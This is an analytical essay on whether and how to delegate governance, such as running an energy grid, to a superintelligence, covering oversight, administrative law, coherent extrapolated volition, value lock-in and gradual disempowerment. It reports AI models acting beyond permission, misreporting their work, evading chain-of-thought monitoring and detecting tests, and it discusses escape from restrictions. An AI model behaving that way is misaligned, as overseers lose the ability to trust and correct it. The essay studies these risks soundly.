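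An inflation target is useful because people can see whether the central bank has met it. If the target is 2% and inflation is 6%, a legislator knows that something has gone wrong without understanding the bank's models. Parliament could set a limit on hours of blackout for the AI running the grid, and anyone could count them. It would be harder to decide whether the AI was to blame for a blackout. Economists can estimate how much of a rise in inflation came from oil prices and how much from the bank's mistakes, but officials would need a model of what would have happened under a different plan to separate the effects of bad planning from those of bad weather, and the AI would have the best such model.

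A superintelligence could also meet its target in ways that defeated the purpose. It might avoid blackouts by paying factories to close whenever power was short, which would put people out of work. Parliament could add a target for factory closures, but Rost points out that the system might understand better than anyone how well each target captured what people cared about. Parliament would then need the system's help to decide which targets to judge it by.

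Testimony would probably be weakened more than other forms of oversight. Legislators can question a central banker because their advisers studied much the same economics and can recognise an evasive answer. A superintelligence might give a clear, friendly and incomplete explanation that no adviser could fault. Where results come quickly, officials with patience but no exceptional intelligence could still ask it for predictions with specific dates and compare them with what happened.

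The threat of dismissal gives a central banker a reason to behave well, and dismissal removes one who doesn't. An AI may not care about its career, so the threat might not influence it. Removing it would still protect the public, as long as people could run the grid without it and its replacement didn't have the same flaw.

Rost's most important point is that these checks normally work independently. Even if a central bank is secretive, parliament can still ask it hard questions and its governor can lose her job. If each of three independent checks catches 70% of bad decisions, only 2.7% get past all three. But if every check depends on the same ability to understand the system, they may all miss the same 30%.

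He concludes that the checks on a superintelligence would degrade together. That is likely true of testimony and of any penalty that depends on assigning blame. Counting hours of blackout requires much less understanding, so it could still work after the other checks had failed, though it would reveal only the failures people had thought to measure.

### Whether competing AIs would restore the checks

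Rost analyses a single system, but he suggests that several superintelligences with different goals might check one another. The ministry could ask one system for a plan and use two others, built by different companies, to look for flaws in it.

Questioning by a rival AI could restore much of the value of testimony, because the questioner would be as capable as the witness. Officials would need to understand only the points in dispute. If the rival objected that the plan assumed an undersea cable would work 95% of the time, when similar cables had worked 80% of the time, an engineer could check the records.

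The benefit again depends on the systems making different mistakes. If 5% of a plan's flaws come from an error in data that all the systems learned from, the ministry probably won't catch those flaws by adding more systems.

The systems might also cooperate with each other instead of with the ministry. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face when they were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test. The incident is weak evidence about how rival systems would behave, because these agents belonged to one company and were not assigned to police one another, but it does show that using many systems is not a safeguard by itself.

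Competition would do less for legitimacy. If all the systems recommended the same plan and nobody could assess it, the ministry would have more reason to trust the plan but still couldn't explain it to the villagers. If the systems gave different answers about something no engineer could look up, officials would have to choose between them. And people who could restrain one machine only with the help of another would still depend on machines they didn't control.

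### Lessons from administrative law

Government agencies often know more than the legislators who create them and the judges who review their work. They may also drift from their purpose, for example when the industry they regulate gains influence over them. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks at how American administrative law handles these problems. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, but the methods it describes would also suit an energy system.

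Under US law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. An instruction to run the grid in the public interest would give a superintelligence almost unlimited discretion. A legislature could instead tell it to keep the expected electricity shortfall below 5,000 megawatt-hours a year at the lowest cost, and forbid it to put reactors near homes without a separate vote. Judges could then tell whether the system had obeyed, and elected politicians would have made the choices about reliability and risk.

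Courts also use procedure to make up for what they don't understand. They can check whether an agency gave reasons and considered all the evidence, even if they can't tell whether its decision was right. Agencies usually have to publish proposed rules and respond to comments, which can bring in local knowledge. A fisherman might know that the seabed near the proposed reactors shifts after winter storms. If the system had to follow the same rule, it would have to respond to his comment before anyone started building.

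In 2024 the Supreme Court ended its practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws they administer. Caputo says the court thought this deference had given agencies too much autonomy. Letting a superintelligence interpret the limits of its own mandate would be unwise, whether or not the ruling was right for human agencies.

These procedures are weakest where they depend on honesty. An agency must give its real reasons and may not invent better ones later. Officials who invent reasons may be exposed through their emails or by colleagues. A superintelligence could produce a complete and persuasive record that had little to do with why it acted.

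Caputo hopes that AI will eventually be easier to check than people are, partly because researchers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests. A court shouldn't assume that a model's written reasons are its real ones, though results for two models don't show that monitoring is bound to fail.

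Caputo still thinks relying on greater expertise can be sensible, since a legislature that tried to do every agency's work would have no time to represent anyone. In one of his examples, an AI proposes the level of risk at which a company must test a model more thoroughly, and an accountable person may still have to accept or reject the proposal. He calls his analysis preliminary and notes that administrative law fits many of AI's problems poorly.

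### Decisions that must stay human

Some decisions may not belong in any grant of authority. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) calls these the Non-Delegable Core. They include decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or require moral judgement about circumstances that nobody could fully specify in advance. A person must take part in making such a decision and answer for it, not just supervise from a distance or review the result afterwards.

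Engin and colleagues argue that a legitimate decision needs someone who can bear responsibility for it, and whom others can punish, remove or overrule. They leave open whether machines would decide badly. They expect the pressure to delegate to grow as AI improves, because people will find it harder to argue with a system that is usually right.

Their example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to people who had received welfare payments. The government gradually removed human review, hundreds of thousands of the debts were unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The case shows how human review can disappear and what may follow, but because Robodebt performed badly, it is weak evidence of how people would treat a machine that performed brilliantly.

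Engin and colleagues answer three objections:

- People write the rules that the machine follows, so its decisions are really theirs. The reply is that the core consists of decisions for which rules written in advance are inadequate.
- A second AI could review the first. The reply is that this adds another machine without reaching anyone who can take responsibility, so competing AIs could catch errors but could not supply accountability.
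- A good algorithm may be more consistent than a human bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. They consider this the strongest objection and accept that these are real improvements, but reply that they don't change who answers for the decision.

The reply to the third objection works better for decisions that can be reversed. If a machine wrongly fines a power company, a human judge can cancel the fine, and it may not matter much that nobody took part in imposing it. But an appeal is useless after a machine has had a village demolished. The case for involving a person from the start is strongest when nobody can undo the harm.

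In energy policy, the core would plausibly include forcing villagers to sell their land and choosing where to bury nuclear waste, but not deciding which gas plant should run tomorrow afternoon. But building a reactor is also hard to undo, and a broad reading of "irreversible" would cover most large investments. Engin and colleagues leave the boundary in each field for later work.

Nobody can take part in a split-second decision to cut power to a district in an emergency, but such emergencies are predictable enough that people can agree beforehand on the order in which districts lose power. Someone should also watch the results over time, because a system that cut off the same poor district every winter would be treating it unfairly, even if each cut could be defended. Engin and colleagues want an institution that can detect and correct such patterns.

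The hardest question is what the human decision-maker should do with the machine's advice. Engin and colleagues consider deferring to a system a form of delegation. A minister who approved the coastal site only because the system recommended it would therefore not have kept the decision in human hands. If she relied on her own judgement instead, she would sometimes reject a better plan, which might lead to higher bills or more blackouts. Engin and colleagues accept that failing to use a capable system can also harm the public, but they don't say how much harm would be too much.

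### Whether the limits would hold

Rost describes three ways in which a limited grant could expand. Parliament, pleased with how the system runs the grid, might add gas supply, then transport, then housing, with a proper vote each time. In a severe cold spell, the system might save lives by exceeding its powers, and parliament would then find it hard not to approve. The boundaries are also vague. Electric cars and heat pumps affect the grid, so the system could claim that it needed to control the price of charging a car. Rost suggests a different remedy for each: a constitution that makes extensions difficult, emergency rules written in advance, and an independent body to settle boundary disputes.

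Experience in the European Union suggests that such a body would need binding power. National parliaments can object to a proposed EU law if they think countries should decide the matter themselves. In 2012 twelve of them objected to a regulation on the right to take collective action, such as strikes, and the European Commission withdrew it. But the Commission could legally have gone ahead, and it said it withdrew the proposal because member governments didn't support it. If parliament could only ask a superintelligence to reconsider, it would likewise have no way to stop the superintelligence if it refused.

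All of these limits depend on corrigibility. A corrigible superintelligence would accept restrictions that it was able to escape, and Rost finds each explanation for this unsatisfactory. It might value accepting them, but engineers would first have to solve the alignment problem. Its design might make escape impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system that capable. Or it might be too weak to escape, but then it wouldn't be the system he set out to analyse.

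He leaves open a fourth possibility, that the machine would decide on its own that keeping people's trust was worth the restrictions. That would be welcome, but a system that accepted correction because of its own calculations could stop accepting it if those calculations changed.

The Roman Republic faced a human version of this problem when, in an emergency, it gave one man, the dictator, great power for up to six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes such restraint partly to Roman society, which expected a dictator to give up power and could punish him if he didn't. Sulla and Caesar, who had armies behind them, later held the office without the six-month limit.

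Present AI systems don't reliably stay within their limits. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* explains that, in internal tests, the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done.

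OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks, according to Mint. The energy ministry would face the same trade-off. It would want a system that kept working when a supplier was late or a form was missing, but that stopped at the limit of its legal authority. A system trained to get past obstacles might also try to get around legal limits.

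More capable models aren't always worse at staying within bounds. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra kept to its authorised scope better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also caught the problems with GPT-6.1 and held the model back, so a human check worked even though the model failed to restrain itself. But the check worked because testers could recognise the bad behaviour, and they might not recognise it in a superintelligence.

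OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then the company had resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to the company's findings, which thezvi quotes, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. A parliament deciding whether to renew a superintelligence's authority would have to rely on similar tests and on the system's own reports. A system that recognised the tests could behave well until after the vote.

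## Asking the machine what people would want, and the risk of fixed values

A parliament that renews a superintelligence's authority still has to decide what the system should aim for. In the cases so far, a particular group made that choice. Researchers picked equality multiplied by productivity, for example, and economists picked a discount rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, didn't think programmers or anyone else should have that power over the rest of humanity. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and act on those wishes where they agree.

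Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so handing Fred box A would follow his request without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky calls this deeper want Fred's volition. Extrapolating it means working it out from what Fred is like now.

### From one person's wishes to everyone's

A country might have to choose between faster growth, which needs much more energy, and a plan that cuts energy use but leaves incomes lower. If 60% of voters favoured growth in a poll, a superintelligence that followed Yudkowsky's proposal would consider more than that result.

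The machine would start with the wishes of everyone alive, including foreigners and people its programmers consider foolish. Yudkowsky thought programmers who built in their own test of who is wise would be taking over the world by proxy. People not yet born have no minds to model, so they would count only as far as the living would care about them.

The system would then predict how each person's wishes would change. A steelworker might favour growth because she expects the other plan to close her plant. If she knew more, she might see that the plant would survive. If she thought faster, she might realise that she wants the extra income mainly to retire early, and that a shorter working week would suit her better. If she dislikes the campaigners for lower energy use but wishes she were less spiteful, the system would give her spite less influence. It would also predict how her views would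 develop over years of living and arguing with other people, whose views would be changing too. Yudkowsky calls the difficulty of explaining the result to her present self "distance". She would accept a short-distance conclusion as soon as she heard it, but a long-distance one would make no sense to her.

When the system combines these wishes, strong and settled ones count for more than weak or confused ones. Yudkowsky says a weak, confused wish held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He gives no formula, but if each strong wish counted seven times as much as a weak one, the 10% would win 70 to 60.

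Where people's wishes still conflicted, the system would leave the options open and wait for people to decide. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the extrapolated public stayed divided over growth, but nearly everyone would regret a coal-building programme that ruled out the other plan for fifty years, the system would block the programme and leave the rest to ordinary politics. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would ask a programmer for help or shut down safely. A government that asked which plan to adopt might therefore get no answer.

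### Why Yudkowsky didn't want a list of principles

Yudkowsky pointed out that many living people could remember when black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. He expected later generations to be just as appalled by something that people now consider normal. A machine with a fixed list of principles would preserve its authors' mistakes and ignore whatever they left out. In his 2010 paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition," Tarleton likewise prefers a system that discovers which goals people would want on reflection to one that follows a single moral theory.

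In Yudkowsky's proposal, the system must also determine whether people would want to replace it. If they would, it rewrites itself, shuts down, or hands over to something else, such as a constitution or a legislature. The process starts from today's values, but the design doesn't require it to end with them.

He revised part of the essay within two days and added a note explaining why. He had confused a procedure for finding out what arrangements people would want with a description of a pleasant world run by that procedure. He now thought the rules about how much agreement the system needs belonged to the description, because they could make a poor first version too hard to replace. LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that he considered the whole proposal obsolete almost immediately, but in the note he kept the procedure as a starting point and warned that he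 might scrap it the following year. He later explained that the system should act only on the parts of people's wishes that agree, and that "coherent" was not a prediction that they would.

### Different starting points and no way to check

The result could depend on how programmers set up the prediction. In the example above, the 10% win if a strong wish counts seven times as much as a weak one, but they lose 60 to 50 if it counts five times as much. The order of the arguments might matter too. The steelworker might settle on growth if she first spent a year studying poverty, and on lower energy use if she first studied the climate.

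*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels and over different periods, and that it is unclear which should have authority. People also form preferences partly by interacting with AI, so a system might extrapolate from wishes it had helped create. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and plans for many actors with different goals.

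Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and he didn't mind as long as each was a good place to live. He was more worried that programmers would try many definitions and keep the one whose result they liked, so he would allow them about three tries. This limit makes cheating harder, but it doesn't make the first definition neutral. Choosing among three equally likely results gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of influence, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice, while choosing among sixteen gives them 4 bits.

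People also couldn't easily tell whether the system had extrapolated correctly. *Position* (2026) points out that people can already test an AI's accuracy and competence against facts, but they can't test its account of what an idealised humanity would want. If the system concluded that idealised people would approve of a well-meant deception, it would deceive. The paper therefore argues for a minimum standard, including honesty and obedience to law, that no extrapolated wish could override. Yudkowsky refused to build in even a bill of rights, because that would put the programmers' judgement above everyone else's. He guessed that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. But if people can't distinguish a correct extrapolation from a convenient one, a badly drafted rule about honesty may be the smaller risk.

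Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", someone who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it before the system started. That decision would be very hard. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been horrified by interracial marriage, so a judge's horror could mean either that the extrapolation had failed or that morals had improved, and the judge would have to guess which. Yudkowsky also suspected that people would be worse off if the system showed them its reasoning, because they might stop developing philosophies of their own, but withholding the reasoning would leave them even less to check.

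### Hypothetical agreement and consent

Suppose a villager refuses to sell her land for the coastal power station, and the system predicts that after ten years of study and reflection she would agree. The prediction may be right, but she still hasn't consented. Consent is an act that gives others permission they didn't have before, and a prediction that she would consent in other circumstances doesn't give them that permission. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient because they believe she would agree, but they can't use the same belief to overrule her when she is awake and refusing.

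Yudkowsky wrote that between people, if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. He thought a very powerful machine needed different rules, because obeying a request that would kill someone could be as bad as shooting them. That is a good reason for the machine to refuse some requests, but a much weaker reason for it to take land from someone who has asked for nothing.

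The villager might also be among those who would never agree. Yudkowsky imagines a system that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would accept some proposition on reflection. In a country of 10 million adults with the same split, about 2 million would still reject it, so the system couldn't claim even their hypothetical consent. He admits that a selfish 80% might choose to disenfranchise the other 20%, and that his proposal doesn't rule this out. The players in the Democratic AI experiment could at least try a rule before voting on it.

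Yudkowsky replied that the system's conclusions would have no moral authority, so nobody would have to change their opinions to match. He hoped that it would provide only emergency help, and that direct voting would take over as people became wiser. He also argued that somebody has to decide how a superintelligence starts, and that consulting everyone's wishes is fairer than following the programmers'. That makes his proposal better than rule by programmers, but a machine that only advised could tell the villager why it expected her to change her mind, and she could still say no.

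### How values could last for millions of years

The proposal's escape route could fail if a flaw in the first version also made it misjudge whether people wanted it replaced. In *AGI and Lock-in* (dated October 2022 and published online by the research organisation Forethought in 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine how long an institution could preserve its values. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Their argument doesn't require superintelligence.

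Regimes have usually changed because leaders died, supporters rebelled, foreigners invaded or new technology favoured different values. The report argues that an institution run by AGI could guard against all of these. It could store its goals as an entire artificial mind instead of a written text. Officials could then restart that mind and ask it about any new case, which is impossible with the people who wrote the Bible.

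The institution can also correct errors by comparing digital copies. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of getting a given bit of data wrong. If the institution keeps three copies and goes with the majority, the chance of error is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would spread its copies around the world, where no single local disaster could damage them all.

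Copying preserves data, but an AI that keeps learning might still start to interpret its goals differently. For example, an instruction to keep electricity affordable could take on a new meaning once machines used most of the electricity. To check for this, the institution could restart the original AI and have it judge its more experienced successors, or give several copies the same facts in different orders and compare their answers. If some line of thought kept changing the AIs' values, the institution could forbid them from pursuing it, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

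Finally, the institution would need to have no serious rivals. If loyal AIs did all its essential work, it wouldn't depend on people who might rebel. It could even assign an AI to watch each person, and it could stop anyone from building a competitor.

The argument holds only if engineers can align an AGI with the chosen goal, powerful actors agree to establish the institution and give it dominance, and no stronger alien civilisation turns up. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect alignment to be easier in this setting, because the AIs need only human-level ability and the institution can ban more competitive ones. They claim that such stability is feasible, but not that it is likely, and admit they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating.

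The institution would have to control many causes of change, because removing one achieves little if the others remain. For example, according to an analysis the report cites, the average dictator would have held power for only about four more years if people didn't age.

### Gradual lock-in

Leaders could extend their power in stages, without planning for a million years at the start. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes leaders who secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, the leaders have a 59% chance of lasting through five periods, or 310 years, and a 35% chance of lasting through ten, or more than 10,000 years. To last indefinitely, they would have to keep reducing the chance of failure.

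MacAskill writes more broadly about persistent path-dependence, in which an event that could have gone differently affects the future for about as long as civilisation lasts. For example, people in power might remain able to change course but never want to, perhaps because they live indefinitely or design successors who share their views. He expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal estimate, and he is not confident that the events he describes will happen.

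Beliefs could also become fixed without anyone trying to keep power. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled one AI and a group of people who are all estimating an unknown quantity, such as future demand for electricity. The AI learns from the people's opinions and they learn from the AI's, but each treats what it hears as independent evidence. A woman's own guess therefore comes back to her through the AI, and she counts it twice. The group becomes confident of a wrong answer if

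(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person's stated belief, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI's. A value of 1 means full trust, and lower values mean less trust. With 100 people and both trust levels at 0.09, the left side is 0.81, and everyone eventually finds the right answer. If both trust levels rise to 0.11, the left side is 1.21, and the group settles on a wrong answer.

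The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of people. A superintelligence might also recognise its own influence on people's opinions and correct for it. These checks would help most with questions like electricity demand, where new measurements can expose an error, and less with questions that measurements can't settle, such as how to balance growth against energy use or which discount rate is right.

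Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority, unaware that it only summarised their own beliefs. On all four topics, taken from Reddit debates, opinions converged near one extreme. But the simulated people and the authority were copies of the same small language model, and the researchers told the people how far to trust the authority. The simulation therefore illustrates how such convergence could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

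The evidence from real users is mixed. In about 838,000 chatbot conversations over roughly a year, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates studied. When the researchers tracked the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and don't know what caused the drops. People may also write about a narrower range of ideas without becoming less willing to change their minds.

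### Human institutions entrench values too

Supporters of deference can object that humans have never needed AI to suppress dissent. MacAskill cites the Albigensian Crusade (1209–1229), in which the Pope's forces killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France. By 1350, Catharism had disappeared from Europe. A government that refuses to defer to a superintelligence could still use obedient AIs with ordinary human ability to make its own values permanent. An energy ministry that relies on its own judgement can also commit its successors to reactors that run for decades.

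The objection shows that human control doesn't guarantee openness, but not that deferring is just as safe. The people who entrenched values in the past eventually died, and they had rivals and needed followers. A superintelligence with binding authority might have none of these weaknesses. But a good one might protect openness better than people do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. It would need much the same technology as a permanent dictatorship, so people would have to be very sure they weren't building a dictatorship instead.

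### Renewable mandates, delay and several systems

Requiring the AI's mandate to be renewed each term gives people regular chances to change their minds, but only while replacing the system remains practical. Suppose replacing it would cost €1 billion at the end of its first term and €20 billion at the end of its third, because the country has meanwhile lost its own planners. At each renewal, parliament should therefore assess how hard the system has become to replace, as well as how well it has performed.

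Delay avoids that trap, because parliament hasn't yet handed anything over. It also gives researchers time to test whether different ways of extrapolating people's wishes give the same answer. But people go without the benefits while they wait, which could include cleaner air and cheaper power. Values could still become fixed during the delay if a government entrenched its own power or the public kept consulting the same few chatbots.

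Several systems with different goals would let people see alternatives. A country that chose growth could see how people lived in a neighbour that chose lower energy use. But separate systems don't always make people open-minded. Qiu and colleagues argue that an AI tailored to each user would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. MacAskill points out that a world of rival powers could also stop changing if defence became so much easier than attack that each power could keep what it had forever. The two neighbours also couldn't choose their climates separately, because they share an atmosphere.

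Delaying a permanent transfer of authority has one clear advantage over the other two options. A country that waits too long can still hand over power later, but it may never get that power back if it hands it over too early. The advantage shrinks if a neighbour goes ahead and its system becomes strong enough to decide for both countries.

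## Handing over decisions by degrees

People can argue beforehand about a parliamentary vote to give a superintelligence authority, but control could also pass to AI without a vote or anyone deciding that a machine should rule. A power company might let AI set its prices, a voter might ask it whom to support, and an official might approve whatever it recommends, each for a sensible reason. After enough of these choices, people could have little influence over how their country works.

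Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if AI improves slowly and no system ever tries to seize power. Their argument doesn't require a superintelligence, though one would probably speed up every step.

### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think people have more influence because institutions can't run without them. A customer in a rich country can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers' share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. Governments also need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which has given them a reason to build schools and extend the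 vote. A government that lives mainly on oil revenue needs its citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

If AI takes over the work, people could lose this influence while keeping every legal right. Suppose a government collects €100 billion a year, €80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. A general strike that stopped those payments for a month would cost it nearly €7 billion. If AI companies later pay €90 billion of the total, the same strike would cost less than €1 billion, and the government would have much less reason to negotiate. It would also risk less by giving brutal orders, because automated police wouldn't refuse them the way human officers sometimes do.

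Something similar could happen to culture. Ideas that badly harm their believers have tended to disappear, because the communities that adopted them failed. But an idea that AI systems write about, recommend and pass on to one another could spread even if it harmed the people who believed it.

If one institution makes up for the failure of another, it may gain more power over people. For example, if wages disappear, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people who used to fund the government would then depend on it for money, so power would shift from them to the government. The companies could meanwhile spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. And if people asked the state to protect them from AI propaganda, they would give it more control over what they read.

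In the milder version of this future, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues use a simplified economic model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so good pay in the early years would be poor evidence that people were going to be fine. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

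### Whether everyone would lose influence

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post presented as rough notes, argues that the economic step in the case for gradual disempowerment doesn't follow. People might stop earning wages, but some would still own companies, land and machines, and AI could invest on their behalf. These owners would also decide which films and newspapers to pay for. The post therefore considers it more likely that a few people would end up with nearly all the power. It guesses, without using a model, that everyone losing control after engineers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

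This does little for the villagers near the energy ministry's coastal site, who own few shares and would lose their influence in either case. The owners' position may also be less secure than it looks, because property is only worth having if the state protects it. A woman who loses her savings today can go back to work, but she couldn't if nobody needed her labour.

People can also keep formal control after losing real control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has little say in how the government spends it. But British kings noticed they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed. Company owners and presidents would presumably notice too, and truthful AI advisers could warn them early.

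Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that the scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds them back, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does, just as customers who think a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The expectation that machines will rule could therefore cause upheaval before any machine is able to do so.

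Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail. Jedlička's criticism makes a quiet, steady decline seem less likely, but upheaval wouldn't necessarily leave people in control, since a government frightened by riots might give AI more power over policing.

The critical post also suggests dealing with these problems as they appear, because gradual change gives people time to study it and AI could help them respond. That is a good reason not to panic, but the extra time is useful only if people can still act when the problem becomes clear.

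### How advice becomes hard to refuse

Competition can spread reliance on AI even if no company changes its mind. Suppose firms that let AI trade electricity without human review handle a tenth of a country's trading, and grow 15% a year faster than their rivals. After about 16 years they will handle half of it, and after about 32 years 90%. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind like this. That will happen only if the oversight costs more than the mistakes it prevents. If unreviewed trading occasionally bankrupts a firm, the cautious firms may win. A regulator could also require every firm to review its trades, which would remove the cautious firms' disadvantage against domestic competitors but not foreign ones.

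Officials face a different pressure. An official who follows the AI and fails can say that anyone would have done the same, while one who overrules it and fails has only her own judgement to point to. Let b be the blame she gets for wrongly following the system and B the blame for wrongly overruling it. If q is the probability that she is right and the system is wrong, she protects herself by overruling only when

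q > B / (B + b).

If B is ten times b, she needs to be about 91% sure. But if both mistakes would do equal harm, the public would want her to overrule the system whenever she was more than 50% sure. An official who is 80% sure should therefore speak up, but her career gives her a reason to stay silent. This calculation describes incentives and doesn't measure how unevenly blame falls in a real ministry. An inquiry could reduce the imbalance by asking who approved bad advice as well as who rejected good advice.

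People also hand over decisions because it is convenient. The operators of Google's data centres chose to hand routine cooling to an AI, though they kept the power to take back control.

That power is less useful if people forget how to use it. If an official checks 200 recommendations a year and the system is right 99% of the time, she will see about two mistakes a year, which gives her little practice at spotting them. Skills could also disappear before the AI is good enough to replace them. A student who expects AI to plan power grids has less reason to spend five years learning how, and a company has less reason to train her. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. The resulting shortage of planners makes it harder to do without the AI.

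### Who feels qualified to object

In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", a computer briefly interviews one voter and then decides who will govern the country. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), Revel and Pénigaud use the story to ask why an AI that understood people's wishes in detail shouldn't replace voting.

Part of their answer is that citizens authorise a government conditionally and can withdraw their support. They argue that this authorisation would become unconditional if a supposedly superintelligent system shaped the decisions, "for who is qualified to resist a judgment deemed superintelligent?" The word "deemed" matters because a reputation for superintelligence could silence people whether or not the system deserved it. A villager might keep every legal right to oppose the reactors but say nothing for fear of looking foolish.

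Revel and Pénigaud connect this deference to self-respect. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they hold that self-respect depends partly on people seeing themselves as sources of valid claims. On this view, a villager's demand for a clinic deserves a hearing because she makes it, even if no expert has confirmed that she needs one. If officials stopped asking the villagers what they needed and asked the AI instead, she might get a better clinic but lose her standing as a source of valid claims.

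People can let an AI decide how thick a reactor wall should be without threatening their self-respect, just as they can let a surgeon choose how to operate. The argument that deference threatens self-respect is much stronger when people let the AI decide what they should want, or when nobody asks them any more.

Revel and Pénigaud also doubt that there is a single public will for the system to discover. Suppose seven regions rank three energy plans. Four prefer the coastal reactors, then wind, then gas. Two prefer wind, then gas, then the reactors. One prefers gas, then wind, then the reactors. If only first choices count, the reactors win with four of the seven votes. But if a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, wind beats the reactors 9 to 8. An AI that announced what the country wanted would have to pick a counting rule, and its superior intelligence wouldn't make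 that rule the true measure of the public will.

They would therefore use AI summaries of public opinion to inform debate, but not to make binding decisions. Some of their other objections, such as that language models can't take consistent responsibility for what they say, are about current systems and might not apply to a superintelligence.

### How people use AI advice now

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to filter the conversations and rate the risk that each would give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. When the researchers compared the models' ratings with human ratings, more than 95% were within one level on a four-level scale.

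Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. There were also signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't always tell the chatbot.

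About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, as did about 5% of those about society and culture and under 1% of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users also approved of the risky conversations more often than average, so training an AI to win approval could encourage the behaviour.

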